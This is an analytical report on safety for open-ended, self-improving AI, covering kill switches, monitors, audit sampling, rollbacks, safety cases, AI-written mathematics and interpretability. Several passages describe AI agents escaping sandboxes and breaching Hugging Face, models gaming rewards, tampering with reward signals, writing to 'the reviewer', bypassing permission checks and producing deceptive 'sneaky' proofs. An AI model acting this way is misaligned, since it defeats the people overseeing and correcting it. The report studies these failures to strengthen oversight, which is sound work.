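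In November the company announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. Each job gets an identification number from Control Room.
2. When the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the software that runs the model.
3. That software checks whether Control Room still authorizes the job.
4. If a monitor or a researcher has ended the job, the software refuses the request.

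The software starts refusing requests within 35 seconds of the instruction to stop. The delay exists because it stores recent authorizations to handle the number of requests. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request. OpenAI put the check in this software because researchers keep changing the code of individual jobs, which makes that code a poor place for a critical safeguard.

The design protects against a job that ignores an order to stop, but it cuts off only the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the rest of the job may keep running. A script that an agent has already started could go on deleting files. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent test results or figures for how often the system has stopped a job or acted on a false alarm.

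Noticing a problem usually takes longer than 35 seconds. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a test in which OpenAI ran the records of the July attack on Hugging Face through its newer monitors. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the developers already knew about that attack when they ran the test. A live case from September is better evidence, though it is only one case. The monitors flagged a model's unauthorized internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

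People can also dismiss correct warnings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes done this with warnings about flawed training environments, which kept those environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

### How many artifacts an audit needs

Because one safety test can't certify later artifacts, the team has to test again at intervals. Suppose that 1 artifact in 1,000 is harmful, and an auditor checks n artifacts at random and recognizes every harmful one. The chance of finding at least one is:

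1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance is about 10 per cent for 100 samples and 63 per cent for 1,000. Reaching 95 per cent takes 2,995 samples. At ten minutes each, that is about 500 hours of work. If the auditor misses one harmful artifact in five, the number of samples needed rises to 3,744.

Harmful artifacts can remain even when an audit finds none. An auditor who finds none in 2,995 samples can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 artifacts are harmful, but at a rate just below that, 100,000 artifacts would include almost 100 harmful ones.

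The auditor's sample count starts again when the system changes. Suppose the system adopts a new tool after the auditor has checked 1,500 artifacts, and produces harmful artifacts only from then on. The first 1,500 samples could not have revealed them, and another 1,500 would have only a 78 per cent chance of doing so. A full audit after each of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 rounds would need about 240,000 samples, far more than the system produced.

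One option is to freeze a version, generate the samples from it, and resume the search only after the audit. Another is to restart the count only after major changes, such as a new model, tool or evaluator. This takes less work, but it assumes that many small changes don't add up to a large one.

A team can also search for harmful artifacts instead of sampling at random. This may find a rare fault much sooner, but it doesn't show how common the fault is. Gong and colleagues recommend reporting changes in risk separately from the number of faults found, since a better search can find more faults in an unchanged system. A newly found fault may also have existed earlier, and the team can check this by testing saved versions.

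### Rolling back and widening access

If a model fails a test, the team can return to an earlier saved version, called a checkpoint. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before these habits appeared and changed the training environments to keep the model from learning them again.

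In an open-ended run, a rollback may also throw away good discoveries. If the team has a complete record of which artifacts were derived from which, it could instead quarantine a faulty artifact's descendants and keep the rest. Neither method can undo effects outside the system, such as a sent email or a damaged machine.

A normal safety score right after a repair doesn't prove that the repair worked. Gong and colleagues suggest an experiment to find out what persists:

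1. Save a version of the system, then introduce a controlled fault, such as misleading feedback.
2. Let the system update itself for a while.
3. Remove the source of the fault but keep everything the system has learned since, and measure the remaining risk.
4. Repair the system, let it continue adapting, and test whether the fault comes back.

Widening access in stages limits the damage from faults that earlier tests missed. At OpenAI, a model works first in isolated research environments, then for employees, and finally for the public. It must pass a safety review to advance. A laboratory might let a system plan experiments in simulation, then order harmless ones with a person's approval, and only later order some by itself.

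Good behaviour at one stage is limited evidence that a system will behave well at the next. Gong and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns a fast reaching movement in an empty workspace and later uses it near people. An open-ended system keeps changing after its review, so approval could be limited to a saved version, and each later version would start again at the lowest stage.

### People who choose during the search

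People can take part in the search as well as enforce its limits. Picbreeder, a website that Jimmy Secretan and colleagues described in 2008, shows visitors a set of computer-generated images. A visitor picks the ones worth developing, the program makes altered copies of them, and the visitor chooses again. Visitors can publish their results for others to develop further. Kenneth Stanley once started from an image that looked like an alien's face and ended up with a car, whose wheels had developed from the eyes. Nobody looking for a car would have chosen that face, so a search supervised in this way can still produce results that nobody planned.

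People can also share the selection with a program. In 2014 Brian Woolley and Stanley combined human selection with novelty search in a maze. A person watched how the simulated robots moved, picked promising ones, and could ask the program to look for new behaviours starting from them. Woolley and Stanley reported that the combination found solutions in fewer trials and less time than fully automated search.

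Neither project tested safety. A person who chooses the parents sees an artifact only after the program has made it. Pictures are also unusually quick to judge. A person can look at 720 pictures in an hour at five seconds each, but can check only six programs in that time at ten minutes each.

### Tiered review and overseers that adapt

Sheth and colleagues suggest screening every artifact with monitors that use little computing, then passing suspicious artifacts to more capable reviewers. OpenAI already does something similar during training. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity with every token it produces and pass possible problems to increasingly powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's reasoning and actions and can alert people. The company estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as running the models it watches.

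Suppose a run produces 10,000 artifacts, of which 10 are harmful. The first-tier monitor catches 9 of them and also flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones, so the next reviewers have only about 209 artifacts to check. One harmful artifact remains among the 9,791 that the monitor passed. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding it by random checks, an auditor would have to check 95 per cent of them. Tiered review saves a lot of work, but it makes the harmful artifacts that the monitor misses very hard to find.

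A fixed monitor may also fail to recognize new kinds of artifact. Sheth and colleagues therefore propose overseers that learn alongside the system and adjust their thresholds as the search progresses. These overseers might themselves be open-ended, generating new tests as the system develops new behaviour.

The overseer may drift too. For example, an overseer that flags the riskiest 1 per cent of recent artifacts will still flag 1 per cent if every artifact becomes three times as risky, so reviewers will see no increase in alarms. An overseer that learns from the system's output may also come to treat that output as normal. Gong and colleagues add that attackers and defenders that train against each other can specialise in each other's habits and remain weak against other opponents.

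A team can limit the drift by keeping an old version of the overseer, with fixed thresholds and a set of test cases that the system has no access to. The old version won't detect every new danger, but if it starts raising more alarms and the new one doesn't, the team should find out why.

### Evolutionary safety and the changing judge

Gong and colleagues build a framework around this problem. They use "evolutionary safety" to mean the study of how safety properties survive, weaken or recover as a system builds on its own improvements. In their framework, a failure matters if it persists and affects later behaviour or updates. For example, a coding agent might get past a permission check once and forget about it, but the failure matters if the agent saves the trick as a skill, receives a high score and uses it again. A model trained on the agent's work could then learn the same trick.

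Their taxonomy divides a self-improving system into five areas where safety can change:

| Area | What can change | Example of a harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent agent state | Memory, skills, tools, workflows | The agent saves an unsafe repair as a skill |
| Model state | Learned parameters | Training on a new task weakens refusals |
| Evaluation and feedback | Tasks, rewards, judges | A judge rewards finished work and overlooks broken permissions |
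| Computational substrate | Hardware and the platform that runs the system | An automated chip repair weakens access control |
| Meta-level updates and co-evolution | How the system makes and approves updates, and how systems adapt to each other | A new approval procedure skips the security checks |

The last area can do the most lasting damage because an approval procedure that skips security checks can let in many unsafe skills, each affecting the tasks that use it.

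The framework evaluates a system at four levels. A test of a single version measures its current risk, and a comparison of two versions measures what changed with an update. Following a whole sequence of updates can reveal slow or delayed decline, and tracing the lineage shows where a fault may have spread. For a single update, the change in risk is:

change in risk = risk after the update − risk before it

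The same judge must measure both, under the same conditions. The team should also distinguish rates from counts. A system that causes harm in 1 per cent of tasks will have 10 incidents in 1,000 tasks and 100 in 10,000, even though it is no less safe.

This difference doesn't show that the update caused the change. To test that, Gong and colleagues start matched copies of the system and freeze one kind of update, such as writing to memory, in some of them. If the harmful rate starts at 5 per cent and reaches 12 per cent in the normal copies but only 9 per cent in the copies that can't write to memory, then writing to memory accounts for 3 points of the 7-point increase. Shao and colleagues' experiments on self-trained models lacked this kind of comparison.

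The search may also favour risky updates even if it rarely proposes them. Gong and colleagues measure this as:

selection shift = average risk of accepted updates − average risk of proposed updates

If a system proposes two updates equally often, with harm rates of 10 and 30 per cent, the average proposed risk is 20 per cent. If it always accepts the riskier one, the accepted risk is 30 per cent, an increase of 10 percentage points. Calculating this increase requires a record of the rejected updates, which many searches discard.

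All these measurements become harder to interpret if the judge changes. In the next example, two versions of a judge each score two versions of a system for the share of harmful actions:

| | Earlier judge | Later judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 10% | 4% |
| Later system | 15% | 6% |

Both judges score the later system as 50 per cent more harmful than the earlier one. But a team that scores each system only with the judge in use at the time will see measured harm fall from 10 to 6 per cent, because the later judge is more lenient. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend saving old systems and old judges, and scoring each system with more than one judge.

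A fixed judge may never detect a new kind of failure. Adding a newer judge helps, but both may miss the same failures, especially if they learned from similar data. Nobody can calculate what share of unknown failures a judge detects, since nobody knows how many there are. Updates that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. For instance, if one update lets an agent read private files and another lets it publish web pages, the agent could publish the private files.

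The framework gives researchers clearer questions to ask, but Gong and colleagues did not test it on a self-improving system. They leave open how independent the judge must be for its results to be reliable, and when a team can say a system has truly recovered.

### What developers now require of training runs

Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea before deployment. The company believes developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that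 making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, gives the fullest account of the procedure. A colleague from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. They include the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety in their performance reviews.

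These rules protect against a team that has convinced itself of its own argument. However, everyone with a veto works for the company, which has commercial reasons to continue. The guidelines partly address this by giving internal oversight bodies access to the documents and auditors enough access to verify them. They also call for publishing findings after serious incidents, which is too late to stop a run. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

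The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, says that on 1 October OpenAI resumed the training it had paused in September, with its models cut off from the internet. By November, according to Raj, every research job in which a model acted as an agent needed an approved safety case. This rule would cover an open-ended search at the company that used such agents, even if the search involved no training.

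Anthropic has concentrated on the tasks its models train on. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and required every repaired environment to be certified again before use. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in its main training mix for faults such as broken tasks or rewards a model could get by cheating.

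To test what such faults can do, the company then trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In later simulations, with another language model simulating the results of every action, the trained model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and would tamper with its own reward. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of the company's public models. The experiment shows that faulty tasks can make a model dangerous elsewhere. It doesn't show how many faulty tasks that takes, because it concentrated flaws that would normally be spread among sound tasks.

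Anthropic fell behind even though its environments had human owners who could test and repair them. A problem-seeking system whose proposer writes thousands of tasks a day has no such owners, so before the solver trains on a task, an automatic check would have to test whether the solver could get the reward by cheating. The Python checks in *Absolute Zero* do not test for this.

OpenAI's guidelines also require a plan for immediately pausing all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case. In an open-ended run, the system may create that problem itself, for example by inventing a tool that the safety case doesn't cover. The team could list in advance which kinds of new tools, access or evaluators would invalidate the safety case, and pause the run whenever one appears.

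## Keeping the results understandable to people

Pausing a run gives reviewers time to examine the system's output, but this helps only if they can make sense of it. Hughes and colleagues argue that people can't give an open-ended system informed direction unless they at least partly understand the significance of what it produces. They conclude that a system must help its human observers understand its output if it is to be useful as well as safe, since a system that people can't learn from is no longer open-ended for them.

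The claim that people must understand a result for it to be useful goes too far. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. An open-ended system could likewise produce a drug or a sorting algorithm that works even though nobody can explain how. The system might not count as open-ended under the definition, but people would still benefit from what it made.

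The claim about safety is better supported. In the early 1980s, studies linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness in children recovering from viral infections. Doctors already knew that aspirin relieved pain and the main reason why, but this knowledge had not led them to expect the danger. A reviewer therefore has to ask separately whether an artifact is correct, why it works, and what could follow from its use.

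### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that they concern 372 problems, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

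Several mathematicians suspected that the model had set some of the problems itself, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. They suspected this because some questions were very specific or contradicted what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about it.

People read mathematics far more slowly than this model writes it. Many of the manuscripts are more than 100 pages long, according to The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026). If a specialist needed 40 hours for each, reading all 722 would take about 16 years of full-time work. Few people know any one of these subjects well enough to read at that speed, so recruiting more mathematicians in general would not help much.

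### What a machine-checked proof confirms

Proof checkers can take over part of the work. OpenAI used Lean, which has its own programming language for writing proofs. Infobae reports that, according to OpenAI's repository, about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* gives a figure of 300 results, which would be consistent with that share. The Week cites a much lower count from *The Economist*, which found checking code for only 127 papers. The two counts may use different units, since one Lean proof can cover a main result that several papers discuss.

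By either count, most of the manuscripts had no such proof. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Zvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that none of the three had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

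A Lean proof confirms only the statement that a person or a model wrote in Lean. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that they don't match. In one lemma, the estimate in the written paper is stronger than the one proved in Lean, as if the paper gave an error below 0.01 and the Lean code proved only that it is below 0.1.

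Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is true, but a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why is studying an argument that no computer has checked. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) reports that Leo de Moura, who co-founded Lean, told a symposium at Stanford in spring 2026 that people will still have to check whether formal statements capture what a paper means.

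### Reading the manuscripts

Specialists who tried to read the manuscripts had mixed experiences. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other mathematicians better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University says a senior colleague found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. These few early reactions don't show what share of the manuscripts an expert could follow with more effort.

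A week before the release, an independent advisory group of mathematicians had published recommendations for such papers. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) separates papers that a responsible mathematician fully understands from papers that nobody yet understands. The first kind can go through ordinary peer review. For the second, the group asks laboratories to:

- produce a readable version that credits earlier work
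- formalize the proof as far as possible, and say clearly if they have not
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning and the cost
- say how they chose the problems and how many similar ones the model failed to solve
- pay for the work of understanding the results, without directing it

OpenAI followed some of this advice. It released estimates of how much computing it used, statistics on the problems attempted, and summaries of some of the model's reasoning. It did not name the model, and Tom's Hardware and IBTimes Australia report that it did not publish the prompts. AGMAI has nine members, who accept no payment and have no power over any company's decisions.

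Some mathematicians reject the whole approach. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI and to put human understanding at the centre of science. A summit of 32 mathematicians in October made more practical proposals. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes that universities reward people who turn a verified AI proof of an important result into readable mathematics. It also says a paper's authors should collectively understand it in detail, and that no formal or AI check replaces this duty. OpenAI had offered less for an earlier set of results. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the company takes responsibility for the correctness of proofs whose arguments a model generated.

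OpenAI brought in outside scientists for three further results in late October. One result contradicts the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how fast any algorithm can solve certain logical puzzles. Inc. Russia reports that two of the people who formulated the hypothesis in 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, will coordinate the checking with Ryan Williams of MIT. At their request, OpenAI published the proof and its Lean version immediately. Another result, a 1,147-page proof in quantum physics, will stay private until a committee of five physicists is convinced it is correct. Keeping it private avoids confusing many readers, but it also means only a few people can look for mistakes.

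### Foreseeing what a result is for

A result can be correct and well explained before anyone knows what it will lead to. One of the October manuscripts concerns matrix multiplication, an operation on tables of numbers that takes up much of the world's computing. Multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes roughly n^ω steps, where ω is a number that mathematicians have been trying to lower for decades. The manuscript claims that ω is at most 2.25, where the previous record was about 2.37. For n = 10,000, the ratio between the two is:

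10,000^(2.37 − 2.25) = 10,000^0.12 ≈ 3

This suggests a threefold saving, but the formula leaves out a constant factor, which can be enormous for algorithms of this kind. Zvi writes that nobody had yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. Someone may still find one, perhaps by combining the method with another result.

It is also uncertain whether a result could cause harm. Much of the encryption that protects online banking relies on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve quickly. The Week repeats a warning from *The Independent* that the new results could lead to algorithms that solve them, though there is no evidence that AI models have come close. A Lean proof doesn't show whether a result could help break encryption. A laboratory that wants to know before publication would have to ask cryptographers as well as specialists in the problem itself.

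### Teaching people a machine's concepts

Hughes and colleagues suggest designing systems that teach their observers. Lisa Schut and colleagues had tried something close to this in 2023 with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and plays better than any person. They wanted to find ideas in the program that strong players did not already have:

1. They collected positions where AlphaZero clearly preferred one line of play to another, and recorded the activity inside its neural network for both.
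2. They searched for a pattern in this activity that was stronger for the preferred lines than for the rejected ones. Each such pattern was a candidate concept.
3. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for a concept. They kept the concept only if this student then chose better moves in new positions of the same type.
4. They discarded concepts that human games expressed as well as AlphaZero's own games did.
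5. Four top grandmasters tried to solve a set of positions based on the remaining concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted a new set.

In the second step, z⁺ is the network's activity on a preferred line and z⁻ is its activity on the rejected one, each written as a list of numbers. The step searches for a list of weights v, most of them zero, such that v · z⁺ is at least as large as v · z⁻ in the collected pairs. If z⁺ is (3, 1) and z⁻ is (1, 1), the weights (1, 0) give them scores of 3 and 1.

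All four grandmasters did better on the final set than on the first. This is direct evidence of learnability, because they predicted the program's choices better after studying its earlier ones. However, the experiment was small. No comparison group spent the same time on ordinary chess puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from an easier final set.

The method needs many examples of the same idea. AlphaZero could supply any number of chess positions, but a long proof may use its central idea only once. To teach that idea the same way, a laboratory would need its model to produce easier theorems that all depend on it. Teaching also takes the time of a field's best people, and the grandmasters learned only a few of AlphaZero's concepts.

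### Training solvers to be checkable

A designer can also train a system to write answers that are easier to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on school mathematics problems. They used a small language model as the verifier and a much larger one as the solver, which worked in two roles:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. In its helpful role, the solver earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
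3. In its sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, and the cycle repeats.

The sneaky role stops the solver from winning approval through style alone, because the verifier keeps learning to catch persuasive mistakes. As training went on, human judges with limited time also became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions, but less accurate at checking the sneaky ones. Training a solver only to get the right answer made its solutions less legible, and the judges made nearly twice as many errors on them as on those of a less heavily trained model.

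The most legible solver was easier to check, but it gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained for correct answers alone. If training for correctness alone would raise a model's score from 50 to 80 per cent, the legible version would reach about 65. Having a second model rewrite the solution for people might avoid this loss, but the rewritten version may differ from the one that worked, as seems to have happened with the Navier–Stokes paper.

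The experiment used problems with known answers, which open-ended research doesn't have. In mathematics, a Lean check could replace the known answers, and training could reward a solver for proofs that pass the check and that a weaker model can follow. The method is harder to apply where no quick check exists, as in much of biology. Even when a weak model can verify a proof line by line, a reader may still not understand why the theorem is true.

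### New words for machine concepts

The chess grandmasters learned from examples, without names for what they were learning. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in a 2025 position paper that people also need new words, because a machine's concepts don't match human vocabulary. A word such as "good" may correspond to different concepts in a person and in a model.

Researchers have shown how to add a word to a language model. A model represents each word as a list of numbers. The designer creates a list for the new word and adjusts only those numbers, using examples of the concept it should express. The new word then works in a prompt like any other. In the researchers' demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made the answers more varied.

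Later that year Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain such words in plain English. They tested each explanation by putting it into a prompt in place of the new word. If the model behaved the same way, the explanation had captured something about the concept. Sometimes an explanation contained a word that looked unrelated to a human reader but still produced the behaviour. An explanation can therefore pass the test without helping a person understand the concept.

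Most of the new words stood for things people already understood, such as flattery, text length or wrong answers. This made the method easy to test, but it doesn't show whether the method could convey an unfamiliar idea from a machine to a person. Each word also has to save more time than it takes to learn. If a specialist needs an hour to grasp a new term and then saves five minutes on every paper that uses it, they make up the hour after 12 papers. An open-ended system that coins a term for each discovery would only give its readers more to learn.

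### Explaining designs that no person made

When a search produces a design, there is no human designer to ask how it works. Ecoffet and colleagues list the interpretation of evolved agents among the safety problems of open-ended AI. Researchers can sometimes work out such a design by hand. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a tiny neural network had learned to add numbers the way hours add on a clock by using trigonometry, but it took these experts a great deal of effort to work this out.

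Hughes and colleagues hope that automated interpretability could keep pace with a growing system. In a 2023 experiment at OpenAI, Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict how active the neuron would be on other text. Each explanation's score measured how well the predictions matched the neuron's real activity. Just over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3 per cent of the total, scored at least 0.8.

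The scoring method is worth keeping even though the models are old, because it tests an explanation by what it helps someone predict. But another language model made the predictions, and an explanation that helps GPT-4 can be useless to a person. Hughes and colleagues also concede that an explainer for a truly open-ended system would have to be able to explain anything.

A reviewer can study an evolved program or agent by removing parts and seeing what breaks. If it has ten parts, removing them one at a time takes ten extra runs. This misses cases where two parts do the same job, because removing either one has no visible effect. Testing every pair takes another 45 runs, and testing every combination takes 1,023. Automation makes the smaller tests easy to run, but somebody still has to work out from the results what the program is doing.

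### Smaller artifacts and smaller steps

The search itself can favour artifacts that people can read. FunSearch looked for short programs that generate a mathematical object, instead of the object itself. A mathematician may see a pattern in a program of a few lines that would be hard to find in a list of hundreds of points. Researchers who read one of its programs noticed a symmetry they had not known about and used it to improve the next search.

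Small steps between artifacts also make them easier to understand. Hughes and colleagues explain that POET's obstacle courses are learnable because each new course differs only slightly from its parent, so knowing a course's ancestors helps predict its features. A designer could also cap the total change with a complexity budget for the whole run, based on how fast people read. If reviewers can study 2,000 lines of code a week, the system could add at most 2,000 new lines a week to its archive, with reused code counted once. If it makes 20 programs a week, each could have an average of 100 new lines.

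Such a budget would exclude some valuable results, since no reviewer could fit a 1,147-page proof into it. A limit on length is also easy to game, because a search may squeeze several operations into one line, which makes the program harder to read. It would be better to time people as they read a sample of the artifacts and tighten the limit when reading times rise.

### How far written reasoning can be trusted

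Reading a model's written reasoning seems to be the easiest way to find out how it reached a result, but in early September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, a Romanian news report, also reports that three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed wrote to its board about the same problem, warning that this reasoning could become opaque to human supervisors. An OpenAI research manager replied in an internal note that he fully agreed with their recommendations.

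The company and its critics agree that monitoring has become harder, but neither statement includes a measure of how much. An experiment from 2025 shows how this could be measured. Researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into questions and picked out the cases where a model changed its answer because of the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 per cent of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Those models are long out of date, so the figures don't apply to Astra, but the same test would work on any new model whose full reasoning the tester can see.

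An alarming passage in a model's reasoning gives a reviewer reason to investigate, but reasoning that looks harmless is only weak reassurance. Outsiders have little reasoning to examine for the October manuscripts, since *The Economist* found it published for just ten of them. A summary written by a model may also mislead readers by describing a tidier route to the result than the one the original model took.

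### A test for reviewers

Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal for mathematics, proposed a simple standard at the Stanford symposium. What matters, he said, is whether someone can give a talk about a proof and take questions. This works well for one result. For a system that keeps producing them, a reviewer can ask whether a specialist, after a fixed study time, predicts the system's next results better than before:

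1. Set aside some of the system's newest results, which none of the specialists has seen.
2. Ask the specialists multiple-choice questions about half of these. For a theorem, they might choose which of four approaches the proof takes, or which assumption it can't do without.
3. Give them 20 hours with the system's earlier results and any explanations it offers.
4. Ask similar questions about the other half. Some specialists should get the two halves in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty doesn't look like learning.
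5. Have a comparison group spend the same 20 hours on papers by people in the same field.

If both groups begin with 30 per cent correct, and the first then reaches 50 per cent and the comparison group 38, the system's own results have contributed 12 percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the reviewer would need about 260 answers from each group, or 26 specialists answering ten questions each. Few areas of research mathematics have 52 suitable people with 20 hours to spare, so a real test would probably detect only larger effects.

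The reviewer should repeat the test during the run and look at the scores as well as the improvement. With four choices per question, guessing gives 25 per cent:

| Point in the run | Before study | After study | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 results | 45% | 65% | 20 points |
| After 1,000 results | 35% | 55% | 20 points |
| After 5,000 results | 25% | 45% | 20 points |

In this invented example, study helps the specialists equally each time, so the system passes the test as stated. Yet they understand less and less of what the system is doing, and by the last round they can only guess before studying. A team could set a minimum score after study and, whenever specialists fall below it, pause the search to allow for teaching and rewriting.

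Questions that test whether people understand a system's results need careful design, because people can learn to predict the system from its habits. If a model disproves four out of five conjectures, a specialist who notices this can guess "disproved" every time and be right about 80 per cent of the time without understanding any of the mathematics. Questions about what a result makes possible need different specialists, such as cryptographers for a new algorithm, and may not have known answers yet.

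Failures are useful too, because a specialist who has seen only successes can't learn which problems are hard for the system. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model did not solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Specialists could study part of that list alongside the manuscripts, then try to predict which of the remaining problems the model had failed to solve.

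## Deciding whether such systems should be built and deployed

Even if a team could contain and monitor an open-ended system and understand every result, it might still have no good reason to run it. Building such a system means running its search in isolation, while deploying it means letting its results or actions reach people outside the team. A system that is safe to build may be dangerous to deploy, but arguments about open-ended AI often treat the two steps as one.

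### Building open-ended systems and making them safe together

Hughes and colleagues want people to build open-ended systems because they expect no other route to superhuman AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superhuman AI would, by definition, do a wide range of tasks better than any person can.
2. Human societies gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a system that surpasses people must be able to invent in this way too.
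3. Training a model once on a fixed dataset doesn't give it this ability. An observer who has learned what the data are like will eventually find nothing new in the model's output.
4. Nobody could realistically collect a dataset that taught the ability, because people seldom record how their ideas developed, and because the system has to keep adapting to what its observer already knows.

Kenneth Stanley and his co-authors had made a similar suggestion in 2017, since human intelligence came out of evolution's open-ended search.

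The second step is the weakest. A system could stop learning and remain superhuman, as AlphaGo did at Go after its training ended. Hughes and colleagues could reply that the world keeps producing new tasks, so a system that never invents anything would eventually fall behind. But that would make open-endedness necessary only for staying ahead of people over many years, which is less than they claim. Even a sound argument would show only what superhuman AI requires. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is too dangerous could accept all four steps and conclude that governments should restrict open-ended search.

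Hughes and colleagues want developers to work on safety and open-endedness together, because the right safety method may depend on the system's design. For example, a monitor built for a system that writes short programs may be useless for one that trains new neural networks. In their view, a system isn't worth building unless people can understand and control it. They also warn that safe parts can unexpectedly combine into an unsafe system, and they hope for systems whose safety improves in response to each failure.

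People can learn from failures only if they survive them. Airlines became safer by investigating crashes, but each crash left the investigators and the other aircraft unharmed. A released pathogen might kill millions of people before anyone learned anything from it.

Jeff Clune proposed AI-generating algorithms in 2019 and later co-founded the company Recursive to build self-improving AI. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he says that he expects the benefits to outweigh the harm, that humanity will inevitably build the technology, and that open-ended methods can help make AI development safer. He wants people who care about safety to do this work, and he respects those who refuse.

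His point about inevitability matters most, because it applies even if the technology turns out to be very dangerous. But even if the technology is inevitable, its arrival date isn't fixed. If a skilled team brings a capability forward by a year, safety researchers everywhere lose a year of preparation, and the team's own care has to make up for that loss. Belief in inevitability can also be self-fulfilling, since every company that expects its rivals to go ahead has a reason to do the same.

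### Putting safety before deployment

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) first published their position paper as *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*. They argued that developers must address the risks if deployment is to be safe and responsible. The later title, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI*, puts safety before deployment, and the central statement of the 2026 version goes further, putting it before further development. Yet in the same version, they respond to the charge of over-caution by saying that nobody should broadly constrain development.

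These two statements conflict if "development" means all research, so the paper is probably most usefully read as allowing contained research to continue but requiring evidence of safety before each step towards wider access.

The 2025 version listed three objections without replying to them. One was that open-ended systems are still too weak to do much harm, so safety work can wait. This is much less convincing since AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Those agents were taking a test that people had set, but models with the same abilities could drive an open-ended search. Another objection was that nobody can control open-ended systems, so safety measures are futile. If so, that is a strong reason to keep such systems away from the public.

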